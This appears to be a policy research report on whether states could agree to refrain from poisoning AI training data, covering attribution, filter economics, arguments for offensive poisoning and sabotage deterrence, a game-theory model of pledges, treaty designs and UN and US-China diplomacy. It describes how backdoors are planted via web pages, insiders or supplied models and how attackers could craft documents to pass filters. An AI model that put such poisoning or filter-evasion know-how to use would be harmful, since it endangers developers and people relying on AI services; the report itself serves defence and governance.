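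Extending Gold Eagle to poisoned data would take more than a change to its reporting form. A vulnerability report normally names a product, which its maker can then patch. But the 400 pages might have entered a dozen companies' models, and each company might have to retrain. Publishing the details is also riskier. If the laboratory published a backdoor's trigger, defenders could search their data for it, but anyone else could use it against models that still had the backdoor. Developers would therefore need a confidential warning first, including those in countries that the reporting government distrusts.

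National computer emergency response teams are better placed to pass on such warnings. They already exchange information about malware and hacked servers, and could send a list of web pages in the same way. But they can be slow to reply, and a team that usually deals with infected computers may not know which AI developers to call. The March 2026 guide could help agencies in eight countries describe an incident in the same terms, because it matches its descriptions of poisoning to a US classification of attacks on AI.

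The international network of AI safety and security institutes has more of the right expertise. Ten founding members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya and the EU, launched it in 2024. Its early joint exercises tested how models performed in different languages and how agents handled sensitive information and cyber tasks. They did not test whether anyone had poisoned the models' training data. Britain's institute has the skills for that work, since it helped run the experiment with 250 poisoned documents. But the network has no power to demand a company's data, and China is not a member.

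The EU comes closest to a cross-border reporting system. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office, which works for all 27 member states. Deaths at a hospital caused by poisoned training data could qualify, but a dormant backdoor probably would not, because the EU's AI Act defines a serious incident by harm that has already happened.

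Banerjee and Aarne propose a US centre where AI developers and national security agencies would exchange intelligence about threats. This would be more useful against poisoning than Gold Eagle in its present form, but it would still be a national body. The agencies behind the joint guidance put no limit on its distribution, so a developer in Shenzhen can use the same advice as one in London. Governments have not found a way to share warnings about actual attacks as widely.

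### Can defence replace a promise?

In a 2025 study for the Atlantic Council, Sherman compared security problems with AI data to existing practice and concluded that most have familiar solutions. Poisoned training data and backdoors were two exceptions. Sherman recommends checking suppliers carefully and using newer research on filtering data and testing models. The joint guidance largely supports this assessment, because it describes filtering at web scale as a "best-effort endeavor" and does not prescribe a method.

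A calculation by Banerjee and Aarne shows why even excellent filters may not be enough. They imagine a model trained on 100 trillion tokens and a filter that removes 99.9% of poisoned documents. If 250 documents are enough for a backdoor, an attacker would have to publish 250,000 to get that many through, and those would make up only about 0.0003% of the training data. The American Sunlight Project estimates that the Pravda network publishes that many documents in less than a month.

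The calculation is too pessimistic for more dangerous backdoors. An attacker would have to publish about 500 million poisoned documents, nearly 140 years of Pravda's output, to get as many past the same filter as Hu and colleagues needed to hijack agents. Fewer might work, but the filter would clearly make the attack much harder.

It is also too optimistic because an attacker who knew how the filter worked could write documents that all passed. Banerjee and Aarne also cite research in which defenders missed poisoned datasets even though they knew exactly what the attack was meant to do. They recommend that companies keep their filters secret. This complicates cooperation, because each additional government or company that holds a filter gives spies another place to steal it from.

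How well shared defence can replace a promise not to alter a rival's data therefore depends on the route of attack. Signed records, access controls and careful staff checks are a good substitute against break-ins if developers use them. But a promise would still add something, because the best intelligence services can remain inside well-defended networks for years, and an insider may have a valid signing key.

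Allied governments could do much more themselves to protect against corrupted models and datasets offered for reuse. Their institutes could jointly test the most popular free models and publish the hashes of the versions they tested. A ministry could then use a signature to verify that it had downloaded a tested version, although the tests could still miss a backdoor.

Poisoned web pages are the hardest case for both filters and a ban, because filters will miss some pages and a ban would be hard to define. Faster warnings between countries would probably help most, because a developer that hears about the 400 pages before its next training run can leave them out.

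## Would states gain by giving up data poisoning?

Governments that help one another find poisoned data may still want to be able to poison a rival's. Giving up that option would be a real loss if poisoning were a cheap way to weaken an enemy's army or stop a dangerous AI project, and some American writers have argued that it could be. Their arguments apply mainly to poisoning done by breaking into a rival's systems. The case for restraint is much stronger for data and models that everyone uses, though states would still be tempted to break a promise not to poison them and would disagree about what it covered.

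### A cheap weapon

Corn and Jensen argued only that a covert American poisoning operation could be lawful. Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, goes further in a 2025 Lieber Institute essay and wants the United States to secretly corrupt the training data of its adversaries' military AI, starting in peacetime. An enemy drone might then mistake American vehicles for something else, or a reconnaissance system might misjudge where American forces were. Because this would be covert action, US law would require the president to approve it and notify Congress.

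The argument is mostly that planting bad data takes fairly little effort, while the victim has to check everything its models learned from. Conti thinks the surest method would be to recruit an engineer inside the adversary's programme, although this would also be the hardest and riskiest. The essay describes poison planted by such a person as "nearly impossible to attribute". That seems too optimistic, because a well-run developer logs which employee changed which file, and an engineer who is arrested may talk.

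Conti also expects a benefit if the adversary merely loses confidence in its AI, since commanders who distrust their targeting software may go back to slower human judgement. But the two benefits are hard to get from the same operation. The adversary will lose confidence in its drone only after it suspects poisoning, and it may then look for the poison. If it finds the poison, it can remove it, so that the drone stops misidentifying American vehicles, and study how the Americans planted it.

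Conti expects adversaries to retaliate in kind and considers the United States particularly vulnerable, because its armed forces and their suppliers rely on open-source, commercial and foreign data. Conti therefore proposes building better defences alongside the offensive programme. That would be sensible in any case, but it does not show that the United States would come out ahead if both sides poisoned each other's data.

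Civilian deaths are a more serious problem. An adversary might keep using a poisoned targeting system as long as it still destroyed things, and if the system hit civilians, the adversary could blame Washington. Conti recommends careful targeting, a plan for shaping world opinion, and triggers that work only in clearly military situations. But a model that has learned to misjudge one kind of vehicle may misjudge others too, and the attacker cannot easily test a system it does not possess.

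Poisoned data may also be hard to confine to military systems. Bresnick and Probasco note that Iran has reportedly used commercial AI models to find and target US bases. To corrupt that targeting through training data, the United States would have to poison a commercial product, possibly an American one. Conti accepts that data poisoning could erode trust in AI around the world, but thinks the need to protect American troops justifies it.

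### Sabotage as a deterrent

A different argument for keeping the option of data poisoning concerns AI that does not exist yet. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, consider what would happen if one state tried to be the first to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If it succeeded, it might dominate every other state, and if it lost control of the AI, everyone would be in danger. Its rivals would therefore have good reason to sabotage the project before it was finished, and a government that expected sabotage would be less inclined to race. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

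The sabotage could become more severe over time. States would begin by spying on a project, then use insiders or hackers to corrupt its training data or quietly spoil the training. If that failed, they might openly attack its data centres through their computer systems or power supply and, as a last resort, use missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to get better at cyberattacks, including data poisoning, so that states will not need missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues expect "minimal diplomatic fallout" from some of these attacks, partly because training runs are unpredictable even without interference.

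A promise never to poison data could make the world more dangerous if it removed a mild form of sabotage and left only violent ones. A government that believed a rival was months away from an AI that could overpower it would try to stop that rival, and corrupting a dataset would be better for everyone than bombing a data centre.

However, poisoning is poorly suited to this purpose. Deterrence works only if the other side knows about the threat, and Hendrycks and colleagues themselves write that each state's readiness to sabotage must be common knowledge. If a poisoned training run looks like an ordinary failure, the developer will fix what seems to be wrong and try again, without learning that it has crossed another state's red line. The same uncertainty could make an ordinary failure look like sabotage, and a company that had wasted a billion dollars on a bad training run might prefer to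 blame a foreign intelligence service.

Poison might not delay the project for long, either. A backdoor would not slow the developer down. If poison made the model worse at everything, routine tests would probably reveal it, and the developer could go back to clean data. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a survey of strategies for advanced AI, lists the viability of repeated sabotage as an open question.

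It also points out that the standoff requires AI projects to be secure enough to keep their models away from terrorists and other non-state groups, but insecure enough for rival states to see what they are doing and sabotage it. The access controls and tamper-proof records that Western cyber agencies recommend would make this sabotage harder. A government cannot easily urge its companies to secure their training data while relying on a rival's ability to access it.

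*Against racing to AGI* (2025), which opposes a race to build AI as capable as humans, warns that using sabotage as a deterrent could lead to escalation. States would slow down only if they all believed that going faster carried a substantial risk of sabotage or military conflict. The paper also expects any such deterrence to be temporary, because chips and algorithms will probably keep improving. But it acknowledges that deterrence could allow time to solve technical problems, and that an unrestrained race would also increase the risk of escalation. The choice between keeping and giving up sabotage is therefore closer than it would be if giving it up ensured peace.

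Even if MAIM is a good idea, it gives states no reason to poison the open web. Hendrycks and colleagues want saboteurs to spare data centres that only run everyday AI services, and suggest inspections to tell these apart from dangerous projects. A state that poisons web pages can't limit the damage in this way, because the pages could just as easily end up in the training data for a model that a hospital uses to sort its patients. Reaching Conti's best target, a private military dataset, requires a spy or a break-in. A government that accepted both arguments would therefore give up very little by promising not to poison public data.

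The strongest military reasons for keeping the option therefore apply to poisoning by intrusion, which would otherwise be the easiest kind to ban because it is the easiest to define.

### Who has most to lose?

American and Chinese officials already describe poisoned data as a danger to their own countries. The US National Security Agency and its partners published their joint advice in May 2025. On 5 August that year, China's Ministry of State Security, which runs foreign intelligence and counterintelligence, published its own warning. Zou (2025) reports in *Polluted data poses risk to AI safety, ministry says*, an article in the state-run China Daily, that the ministry cited research in which making 0.01% of the training text false increased harmful outputs by 11.2%. The ministry also warned of manipulated financial markets, public panic and dangerous medical mistakes, and promised stricter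 supervision of data sources.

Both governments have since returned to the subject of data poisoning. The ministry issued another warning on 21 April 2026, according to the research firm Trivium China (2026). That month, Staheli (2026) told a US congressional commission how an attacker could plant false material in blogs and forums that a developer was likely to collect. China's internet regulator then added data poisoning to a four-month campaign against abuses of AI, as the news service MLex reported in *China broadens AI cleanup campaign to target new security risks* (2026).

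These warnings show that both governments fear being victims, but not that either would stop poisoning others' data. Governments that warn their citizens about foreign spies still employ spies. But the warnings do give officials on both sides a problem they can discuss without first admitting to anything.

A state that relies on AI can suffer from poisoning even when nobody has poisoned its models. Hershkovitz points out that the possibility of dormant poison leaves defenders unsure whether a model or dataset is clean. Checking the model's answers may not help much, because human analysts often consult the same sources the model learned from. An analyst who doubts a model's claim about a foreign militia might look it up on Wikipedia and find the same planted sentence. A rival's promise to give up poisoning would not remove this doubt unless someone could verify it, but fewer attacks would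 still mean fewer false sentences.

Data poisoning could do great harm to the United States because its government and armed forces already use AI widely. The country may also have more to give up than others, since its intelligence agencies are among the best at getting into foreign networks. American companies also have reason to be wary of a promise broad enough to cover defensive uses. In *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, lists data poisoning among the methods that companies use to stop rivals from copying their models.

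China's developers have a different weakness, a shortage of Chinese text. Zhang Xi, a professor of cybersecurity in Beijing whom Zou interviewed, said that Chinese text makes up only 1.3% of the world's large-model datasets. According to Zhang, the shortage has pushed developers towards poorer material, such as machine translations and text written by other models. A developer with too little text also can't easily discard every page that looks doubtful. The shortage doesn't necessarily make a backdoor easier to plant, though, because experiments by Souly and colleagues suggest that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their share of the data.

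China also has a growing export business to protect. Fedasiuk (2026) writes in *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks* that Chinese models went from 1% of the world's AI workloads in late 2024 to 30% by the end of 2025. Alibaba's Qwen models had more than 700 million downloads. Fedasiuk, a former State Department adviser, warns that Chinese law requires companies to assist the country's intelligence services, and that buyers have no reliable way to rule out a backdoor.

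That warning gives other countries a reason to be careful, but it also gives Beijing a reason to hold back. If researchers proved that the Chinese government had planted a backdoor in Qwen, customers might abandon all Chinese models, including those from companies that had done nothing wrong. China would lose much less if researchers caught it poisoning a single American military dataset. It therefore has a commercial reason to limit poisoning by supply, and Alibaba would benefit from a promise that buyers could check.

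The countries that import these models probably have the most to gain from restraint relative to what they would give up. Singapore's national AI programme has chosen Qwen as its foundation, and Huawei is integrating DeepSeek's models into what it offers African customers. A small government that builds its public services on a foreign model may lack the staff to test it for backdoors and the means to retaliate if it finds one. It would lose almost nothing by promising not to poison anyone's training data, but the larger powers have little need for that promise.

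Russia is the hardest country to persuade. Few people abroad use its AI models, so it has no large export business to protect, and the Pravda network has drawn a great deal of attention to its propaganda at little cost. Russian hospitals and ministries could still suffer if they used poisoned foreign models. But Russia seems to have less to lose from data poisoning than the United States or China, and so less reason to keep a promise to stop.

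### When would a promise hold?

Each state may be tempted to cheat even if all would be better off with restraint. In a standard game theory model of this problem, two states promise not to poison each other's data, and each gains a benefit L in every period the promise holds. One state considers cheating once for an immediate gain of g. The victim has a probability p of tracing the poison to that state, which would take k periods, and would then end the cooperation for good.

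Governments usually care more about benefits now than benefits later. The model represents this by multiplying a benefit's value by d, a number less than 1, for each period the benefit is delayed. A benefit two periods away, for example, counts for d × d times its full value.

A cheat who is caught loses L in period k and in every period after that. Valued from today, the loss is L × (d^k + d^(k+1) + d^(k+2) + …), which adds up to L × d^k / (1 − d). Since the cheat is caught only with probability p, cheating does not pay if

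g ≤ p × d^k × L / (1 − d)

For illustration, suppose g = 2, L = 1 and d = 0.9, so that cheating is worth as much as two periods of cooperation. If the victim needs one period to trace the poison, a cheat who is caught loses 9, and the promise holds as long as p is at least about 0.22. If the victim needs six periods, the loss falls to 5.3 and p must be at least 0.38. With a delay of 16 periods, even a state that was certain to be caught would gain from cheating.

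If each period lasts six months, six periods are three years, roughly the time it might take in the hospital case to get from the first poisoned page to an accusation. A break-in that shows up in a log the same week would have a much smaller k.

In this model, p is the chance that someone notices the poison and then correctly identifies the state behind it. This is different from an investigator's confidence in a particular accusation. If victims noticed half of all attacks and correctly traced half of those, p would be 0.25, which is high enough when k is 1 but not when k is 6.

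The table gives the lowest value of p at which the promise holds, first with the original numbers and then with one change at a time.

| Assumption | k = 1 | k = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| Cheating is worth twice as much (g = 4) | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Governments care less about the future (d = 0.7) | 0.86 | No value is high enough |
| The victim suspends cooperation for four periods instead of ending it | 0.65 | No value is high enough |
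| A false accusation ends cooperation in 5% of periods | 0.34 | 0.74 |

False accusations end cooperation between states that have kept their word. With a 5% risk of one in each period, cooperation has a 40% chance of collapsing within ten periods even if nobody cheats. False accusations also make cheating more attractive, because a state that cheats has less to lose by being caught if cooperation will probably collapse anyway. In the formula, d falls from 0.9 to 0.9 × 0.95, or 0.855, and the required p nearly doubles when k is 6.

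A victim therefore can't solve the problem just by accusing others on weaker evidence. Suppose k is 6 and a looser standard raises p from 0.3 to 0.5, but also creates that 5% risk of false accusations. The expected loss from cheating falls from about 1.6 to 1.3, so the looser standard makes cheating more tempting even though it catches more cheats. A milder punishment, such as suspending cooperation for two years, would reduce the harm from false accusations, but it would also deter cheating less.

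The model has only two states, while a real accuser might have to choose between several governments, a criminal gang and a group of activists who dislike AI. It also treats each state as a single decision-maker. In practice, an intelligence agency might gain from a successful operation while the country's AI exporters bore the losses if it was discovered. The model makes restraint look harder than it is because it omits sanctions and lost customers, which would increase the penalty for being caught, and the harm that poisoned web pages could do to the attacker's own companies, which would reduce the gain from cheating.

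Other omissions make cooperation look easier. The model keeps g the same in every period, but a backdoor in an enemy's air-defence software might be worth little in peacetime and a great deal on the first day of a war. By then the attacker would expect cooperation to end anyway, so the threat of ending it would no longer deter. The model also leaves out the possibility that a state may cheat many times or may think the other side is already cheating. The thresholds therefore show only that slow attribution, unreliable attribution and fear of war each make a promise harder to keep, and they are not estimates of how good attribution has to be.

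### The quarrel over content

The model also depends on both states agreeing on what counts as cheating. They could probably agree that hacking into a developer's files to alter them counts. For openly published material, they would have to agree on how to distinguish poison from opinion, mistakes or ordinary propaganda, and governments have argued about similar questions for decades.

In 1936 a group of states signed a League of Nations convention in which they promised to prevent radio broadcasts of false statements likely to harm international understanding. The United States never joined, and Britain, France and Australia withdrew in the 1980s. In 2011 Russia, China, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan proposed a code of conduct at the UN under which states would help curb information that undermined other countries' political, economic and social stability, or their "spiritual and cultural environment".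 Western governments feared that such rules would give censorship the approval of international law, because a government could describe almost any criticism as a threat to stability.

China's discussion of poisoned data shows how easily the same dispute could return. *AI* (Lan, 2025), an article in the state-run magazine Beijing Review, describes data poisoning as a cyberattack that deliberately manipulates training data. American officials would largely accept that definition. But the Ministry of State Security's warning covered "biased viewpoints" as well as false information. Zhang told Zou that malicious poisoning includes adding content contrary to China's "core socialist values", and cited foreign models that produced separatist content about Tibet. Zhang also wants China to criminalize malicious data poisoning.

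Under that definition, a Tibetan exile's accurate account of her arrest could count as data poisoning. A Western government could not accept a ban that treated her as an attacker, and it would be right to refuse.

But Western complaints about the Pravda network also concern content. Its articles contain no hidden triggers, and much of the objection is that they spread Russian falsehoods. If a Western negotiator called them poison because they slant a model's answers towards one government, China could say the same of American state media. The negotiator could reply that the Pravda network hides who runs it. That distinction is better because it concerns the publisher's conduct rather than its opinions, but many dissidents also have good reasons to publish anonymously.

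Some poisoned pages would be easy to condemn without judging anyone's opinions. Nobody has a political interest in defending a page that pairs a rare string of characters with gibberish. The pages in the hospital case are harder to condemn because they might claim, in ordinary medical language, that patients at a certain clinic tend to exaggerate their chest pains. That claim is false and dangerous, but so is much of the health advice on the web, and only the author's purpose makes it an attack.

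In paragraph 22 of a July 2025 United Nations report (A/80/257), UN members agreed that there has been a worrying increase in states' malicious use of "covert information campaigns" to influence another state's processes, systems and stability. They added that such campaigns undermine trust and could lead to escalation. The United States formally dissociated itself from four other paragraphs because they mention gender or the UN's development goals, but not from this one.

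Paragraph 22 could help a diplomat who wanted to discuss poisoning by publication. It is about covert campaigns by states, so it doesn't support a government that wants to silence an open critic. But it describes a threat and doesn't ask states to stop doing anything. It also leaves "malicious" undefined, so Russia could apply the word to Western support for the Russian opposition, and Western governments could apply it to the Pravda network.

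Authoritarian governments are not the only ones that worry about hostile information. Digital Watch's *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent cybersecurity mechanism*, an account of the final negotiations, records that Nigeria, speaking for the African Group, stressed that disinformation harms countries recovering from war. Egypt warned that disinformation could push developing countries back into instability. China was concerned about governments politicising the subject, especially when they blamed others for cyber incidents. A Western government that treated every proposal on information as an excuse for censorship could therefore alienate the importing countries that would gain most from protection.

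States adopted the July 2025 report by consensus, but the United Nations' *Compendium of statements in explanation of position* (2025) shows that they disagree widely about new rules. Russia repeats its call for a universal convention on information security. In a joint statement, Russia, China, Iran and eight other states express disappointment that the report does too little to develop new norms and binding obligations. Israel sees no current need for a new binding instrument and wants states to agree on how existing law applies before they write new norms. Australia regrets that a key paragraph on international law does not mention human rights law, which many Western governments would rely on to protect free expression from a ban on harmful content.

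Russia's statement also objects to attempts to split information security into supposedly independent topics, and names artificial intelligence first among them. Moscow says this would widen the technological gap between states. It may also prefer a single broad negotiation because that would give it more chances to include rules on content. When the UN's new permanent forum held its first full session in July 2026, Russia again emphasised binding agreements on information security, according to NAIIS, a Russian association that took part in the preparatory talks. Moscow would therefore find a Western proposal for a voluntary promise on training data too narrow and too weak, even if it prohibited nothing that Russia wanted to do.

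## What could states agree on, and where?

Governments could agree on how existing cyber norms apply to models and datasets, pledge not to poison certain civilian data, adopt confidence-building measures, set up a joint procedure for investigating attacks and helping victims, or negotiate a binding treaty. Russia would probably dislike a narrow, voluntary pledge on training data, but some of the other options would be useful even if Russia stayed out.

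### Five designs

| Design | What it would forbid or require | Routes it would cover | How others would notice a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed reading of existing norms | States should try to keep backdoors out of models and datasets, and should not poison models that run critical services | Supply, and intrusion that backdoors a product or disrupts a service; publication only if the harm is grave | Someone finds the backdoor or the damage and traces it to a state |
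| Narrow pledge | States must not poison models used in health care, power supply or nuclear safety, or plant triggers in listed public collections | All three, for the protected data only | Someone finds the poison and traces it to a state |
| Confidence-building measures | States keep contact points, warn one another of poisoned data and preserve copies of web crawls; they give up no kind of attack | All three | A state doesn't answer a test call, or a copy is missing |
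| Joint procedure | States preserve evidence, answer requests for help and let agreed laboratories repeat tests | All three | A state refuses or ignores a request |
| Binding treaty | Parties must not poison one another's data and must punish people who do | Intrusion and supply; publication only if the parties can define it | Tracing, or inspections if the parties accept them |

Promises to cooperate are much easier to check than promises not to attack. A victim knows when another government has ignored its request, but a government that has planted a backdoor will try to hide it.

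States could agree on how to read the norms in very little text. They could declare that the "harmful hidden functions" in norm (i) include behaviour a model has learned from its training data, and that a package of training examples offered to developers is part of the supply chain. Western governments could accept this without conceding that the eleven norms are incomplete. China has already proposed that suppliers refrain from installing backdoors, so opposing the wording would be awkward for it. Russia, Iran and Cuba might object because they prefer binding rules, and some intelligence services would rather not settle the question. The main weakness is that norm (i) contains no explicit commitment by states not to plant hidden functions.

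A narrow pledge would specify which datasets states must not poison. India and Pakistan made a similar promise in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they have exchanged lists of the protected sites every January since 1992, despite several military crises. Wikipedia and Common Crawl could be listed in the same way because everyone already knows about them. But a list of the private datasets used to run a country's power grid would mostly help saboteurs, so the pledge should protect those by category.

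Khalid (2026), in *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances*, favours this kind of agreement, in which Washington and Beijing would decide which civilian infrastructure stays off limits. He calls it a cheaper option that nobody has tried. He overlooks norm (f) and the 2015 pledge on commercial theft, though the 2015 pledge is a fairly encouraging precedent for a narrow promise about conduct. A more serious objection is that protecting some data might seem to permit poisoning everything else. The drafters could add that the agreement leaves existing law unchanged, but some governments would still read it as permission.

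Confidence-building measures would require the least from intelligence agencies. The UN has run a directory of national contact points since 2024, and more than 100 states have joined it. To handle reports of poisoned data, each contact would also need to know which companies in their country train large models and whom to call there. A useful warning would identify the dataset and version, give fingerprints of the suspect pages, describe the resulting model behaviour and state how confident the sender is. The sender could withhold the trigger until developers had checked their data. A government could send a false alarm to make a rival throw away good data, so the warning should contain enough evidence for the recipient to test it.

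Preserved web crawls would let investigators see what a page contained when a crawler collected it. Common Crawl keeps its old releases, but it is a small non-profit that could run out of money or lose a lawsuit. A crawl is roughly 100 terabytes compressed, so five years of monthly crawls would take up about 6,000 terabytes. Storing a second copy would cost around $6,000 a month at about $1 per terabyte, a typical monthly price for rarely used cloud storage.

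The legal obstacles to the archive are bigger than its cost. Publishers may object to another copy of their articles, and privacy laws may entitle people to have personal data deleted. Governments could reduce these problems by sealing the archive and opening it only for investigations. Developers would also have to keep fingerprints of their training data, because the archive would not show which data they had used.

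A joint procedure would oblige governments to respond when a victim asked for help. The country hosting the suspect pages might have three days to secure the registration, hosting and payment records before companies deleted them. Laboratories that both governments had accepted in advance would then test the pages and publish a technical finding, leaving each government to decide whom to blame. Developers would worry about their trade secrets. Some governments would refuse to question their own companies on a foreign rival's behalf, and these refusals would be visible, though they would not prove guilt.

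The main advantage of a treaty is that it would make poisoning an internationally wrongful act for any state that joined, so a victim could justify countermeasures without having to show that a dormant backdoor violates its sovereignty. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which covers chemicals with both peaceful and military uses, bans toxic chemicals except for permitted purposes. A data treaty could likewise ban planting triggers except for approved research.

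Checking compliance would be much harder than for chemicals. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections, and then secretly ran an enormous germ-weapons programme for years. A few hundred text files are far easier to hide than a weapons factory. Inspectors would have to search intelligence agencies' computers, which no major power would allow. The United States and most of its allies would oppose a treaty anyway, and Russia would probably insist on a much broader one that covered content.

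### What a pledge might look like

The following wording is an illustration, and no government has proposed it:

> Our government will not alter, plant or supply data or models so that an AI system endangers patients, interrupts electricity supplies or weakens nuclear safety. We will not plant hidden triggers in the public data collections listed in the annex, directly or through web pages gathered for them, and we will not break into those collections to alter them. We will not order, pay for or knowingly assist such acts by others.

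The words "or models" bring in direct edits to a model's neurons.

The pledge would leave military data mostly unprotected. An army could still corrupt an enemy's private library of tank pictures, because the United States and China would be very unlikely to sign a pledge that banned this. But it could not plant a trigger in Common Crawl, even one that only an enemy's targeting model would respond to, or poison the software that balances a civilian grid, even if that grid supplies an enemy air base. The pledge would protect military patients as well as civilian ones, since the Geneva Conventions already protect military hospitals.

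Armed forces would object most to the clause on electricity, because the laws of war sometimes permit attacks on power supplies. Some governments would want that clause to lapse when a war began. Even so limited, it would be worth having because it would forbid governments to plant poisoned data in peacetime.

The pledge's wording does not cover ordinary propaganda. A government that publishes slanted articles, openly or through front companies, has not planted a trigger or broken into anything, and a model's flattering answer about a president does not endanger patients. A Tibetan exile's account of her arrest would therefore not count as poison, but the pledge would also not help Western governments against the Pravda network's usual output.

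False health claims are harder to classify. If a state spread a rumour that a vaccine is deadly and a model learned it, the state could reply that it had wanted to mislead people, which the pledge does not forbid. That excuse would be weaker if a website had shown the rumour to crawlers and different text to human visitors, because nobody hides text from people they want to persuade. The drafters could list signs like this in a note, so that the dispute would be about how someone published the material as well as what it contained.

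Artists could keep using Nightshade, because the pledge binds only governments and the tool plants no hidden trigger. If a state university built a similar tool with public money, a rival might complain that the government had funded poisoning, but the complaint would fail because the pledge's last sentence covers only help with acts that the pledge already forbids. The same reasoning would normally protect an American company that adjusts its model's answers to make them poor training material for anyone trying to copy the model.

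The wording is flawed because it also covers some legitimate work. Britain's AI Security Institute could still help run experiments like the one with 250 poisoned documents, because the researchers poisoned only their own models. But a government researcher testing whether planted text gets into a real crawl would have to plant some. People who write tests for AI models also put unusual strings of characters in their files so that developers can find the files and leave them out of training.

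A better text would define a trigger as a signal that turns on harmful behaviour, which would exempt these markers. It could also allow live tests if the collection's maintainer agreed beforehand. Secret live tests should stay banned, because otherwise a saboteur who got caught could claim to be a researcher.

### The hospital case under each design

Suppose that a foreign government really did arrange the 400 web pages in the hospital case.

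An agreed reading of the norms would change little, because norm (i) barely applies to web pages and norm (f) might not protect this hospital. It would have helped much more if the hospital had downloaded a backdoored model.

The narrow pledge would clearly forbid the operation, since its purpose was to endanger patients. If the government had signed, its lawyers might have refused to approve the plan. If the government went ahead anyway, it would deny involvement, and the victim would have to prove that the government was responsible. The signed pledge would make the accusation simpler and more embarrassing, but it would not provide any evidence.

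Confidence-building measures would probably help other hospitals more than this one. Once someone had found the pages, a warning could reach developers who had not yet trained on them. Archived copies and the developer's own records might also raise the illustrative probability that the pages caused the behaviour from 0.8 to 0.95. Confidence in the whole account would rise only from 0.19 to about 0.23, because nobody would know much more about who published the pages.

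The joint procedure would help with that. Suppose the hosting country's registration and payment records raised the probability that one operator planted the pages from 0.7 to 0.95, and the probability that he was working for the marketing firm from 0.6 to 0.9. Together with the better records of the training data, this would bring the overall probability to about 0.46. Most of the remaining doubt would be about who the firm's client was. If the firm was in the guilty state, investigators could expect little help identifying the client, because that was the question that mattered most to that state.

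A treaty would let the victim take countermeasures if both countries had joined it and it covered web pages. But the victim's account would have only a 0.46 probability of being true, so its lawyers should advise against countermeasures. The treaty would become much more useful if the victim could establish from intelligence who had hired the firm.

### The UN's two forums

The Global Mechanism, the UN's permanent forum on cybersecurity, is the obvious place for states to agree on a reading because it inherited the eleven norms. It held its first substantive session in New York on 20–24 July 2026. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security*, an analysis from an EU-funded research project, says the forum works in five-year cycles, with a review conference in the fifth year. It decides by consensus, so any state can block a text. In July, delegations disagreed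 even over how to appoint the people who will run its two thematic groups.

Those groups plan to meet for the first time on 7–11 December 2026. One deals with specific threats, and the other with capacity building, which means helping countries that lack cyber skills. They allow more technical discussion than the plenary, but they cannot make decisions. A proposal on training data could start in the group on threats. The EU might support it, since EEAS's *EU promotes global cooperation on cybersecurity at first UN Global Mechanism session* (2026) lists practical work on the cybersecurity implications of AI among the EU's priorities.

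A more immediate problem is that any state can keep outside experts out of the forum's plenary sessions. The rules published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, let a state block a company, university or non-profit without giving a reason. States blocked 50 of the first 92 applicants. According to EU Cyber Direct, many of those blocked were researchers or organisations that operate networks, and the chair's talks with the objecting states did not change their positions.

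Excluding outside experts would damage a discussion of poisoned data more than most discussions, because private organisations hold the data and know how to test it. States disagree about whether the thematic groups may hear from experts whom the plenary has excluded. A government could instead put a data specialist on its own delegation, although poorer countries would find that harder.

EU Cyber Direct expects the forum's early results to be practical. It suggests turning the contact directory into a working tool for crises and agreeing how existing norms apply to threats such as ransomware. Agreeing how those norms apply to data poisoning would fit that programme. A pledge would be harder to agree on, because Russia and its partners would ask why states should negotiate a voluntary promise before a treaty. The forum also lacks the closing deadline that used to push delegates towards a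 compromise, so even a short text could take years.

The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance is better attended but has less to do with security. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports that delegations from 163 countries attended the dialogue's first session, in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. The next will be in New York in May 2027. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the current mandate allows no sessions after that, and that some participants in a discussion they organised found the Geneva talks abstract.

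The dialogue has only one meeting left, so states could not easily use it to agree on any of the five designs, but it could help countries that rely on foreign models. In the consultations before Geneva, governments ranked capacity building first, while most other groups put safety first. Helping these countries test imported models for backdoors would serve both aims. The UN's scientific panel on AI, which reports to the dialogue and has a three-year term, could also review how common poisoning is. Its co-chairs have declined to make policy recommendations, which might make its findings easier for rival governments to accept.

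El Salvador's ambassador, Egriselda López, chairs the Global Mechanism and co-chairs the AI dialogue. She could ask the panel for evidence and present it to the cyber diplomats, who would otherwise have only what each delegation chose to bring.

### Washington and Beijing

The talks between the United States and China matter most for a pledge, because the two countries have the leading AI developers and considerable capacity to attack each other's developers. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on advanced AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports that they also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces. The summit produced no promise to refrain from any kind of attack on AI.

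The governments have not settled on a name for the subject. The White House calls it "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, and *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that both leaders agreed to use it. But the Chinese State Council's version, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes beside the American one, uses "AI" throughout. That difference may be harmless, but the White House fact sheet also doesn't define "incident", which is a practical problem.

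In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China would exchange practices for testing models before release, without any commitment to slow down (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The next round of talks was due by the end of November, but neither side appears to have announced any results.

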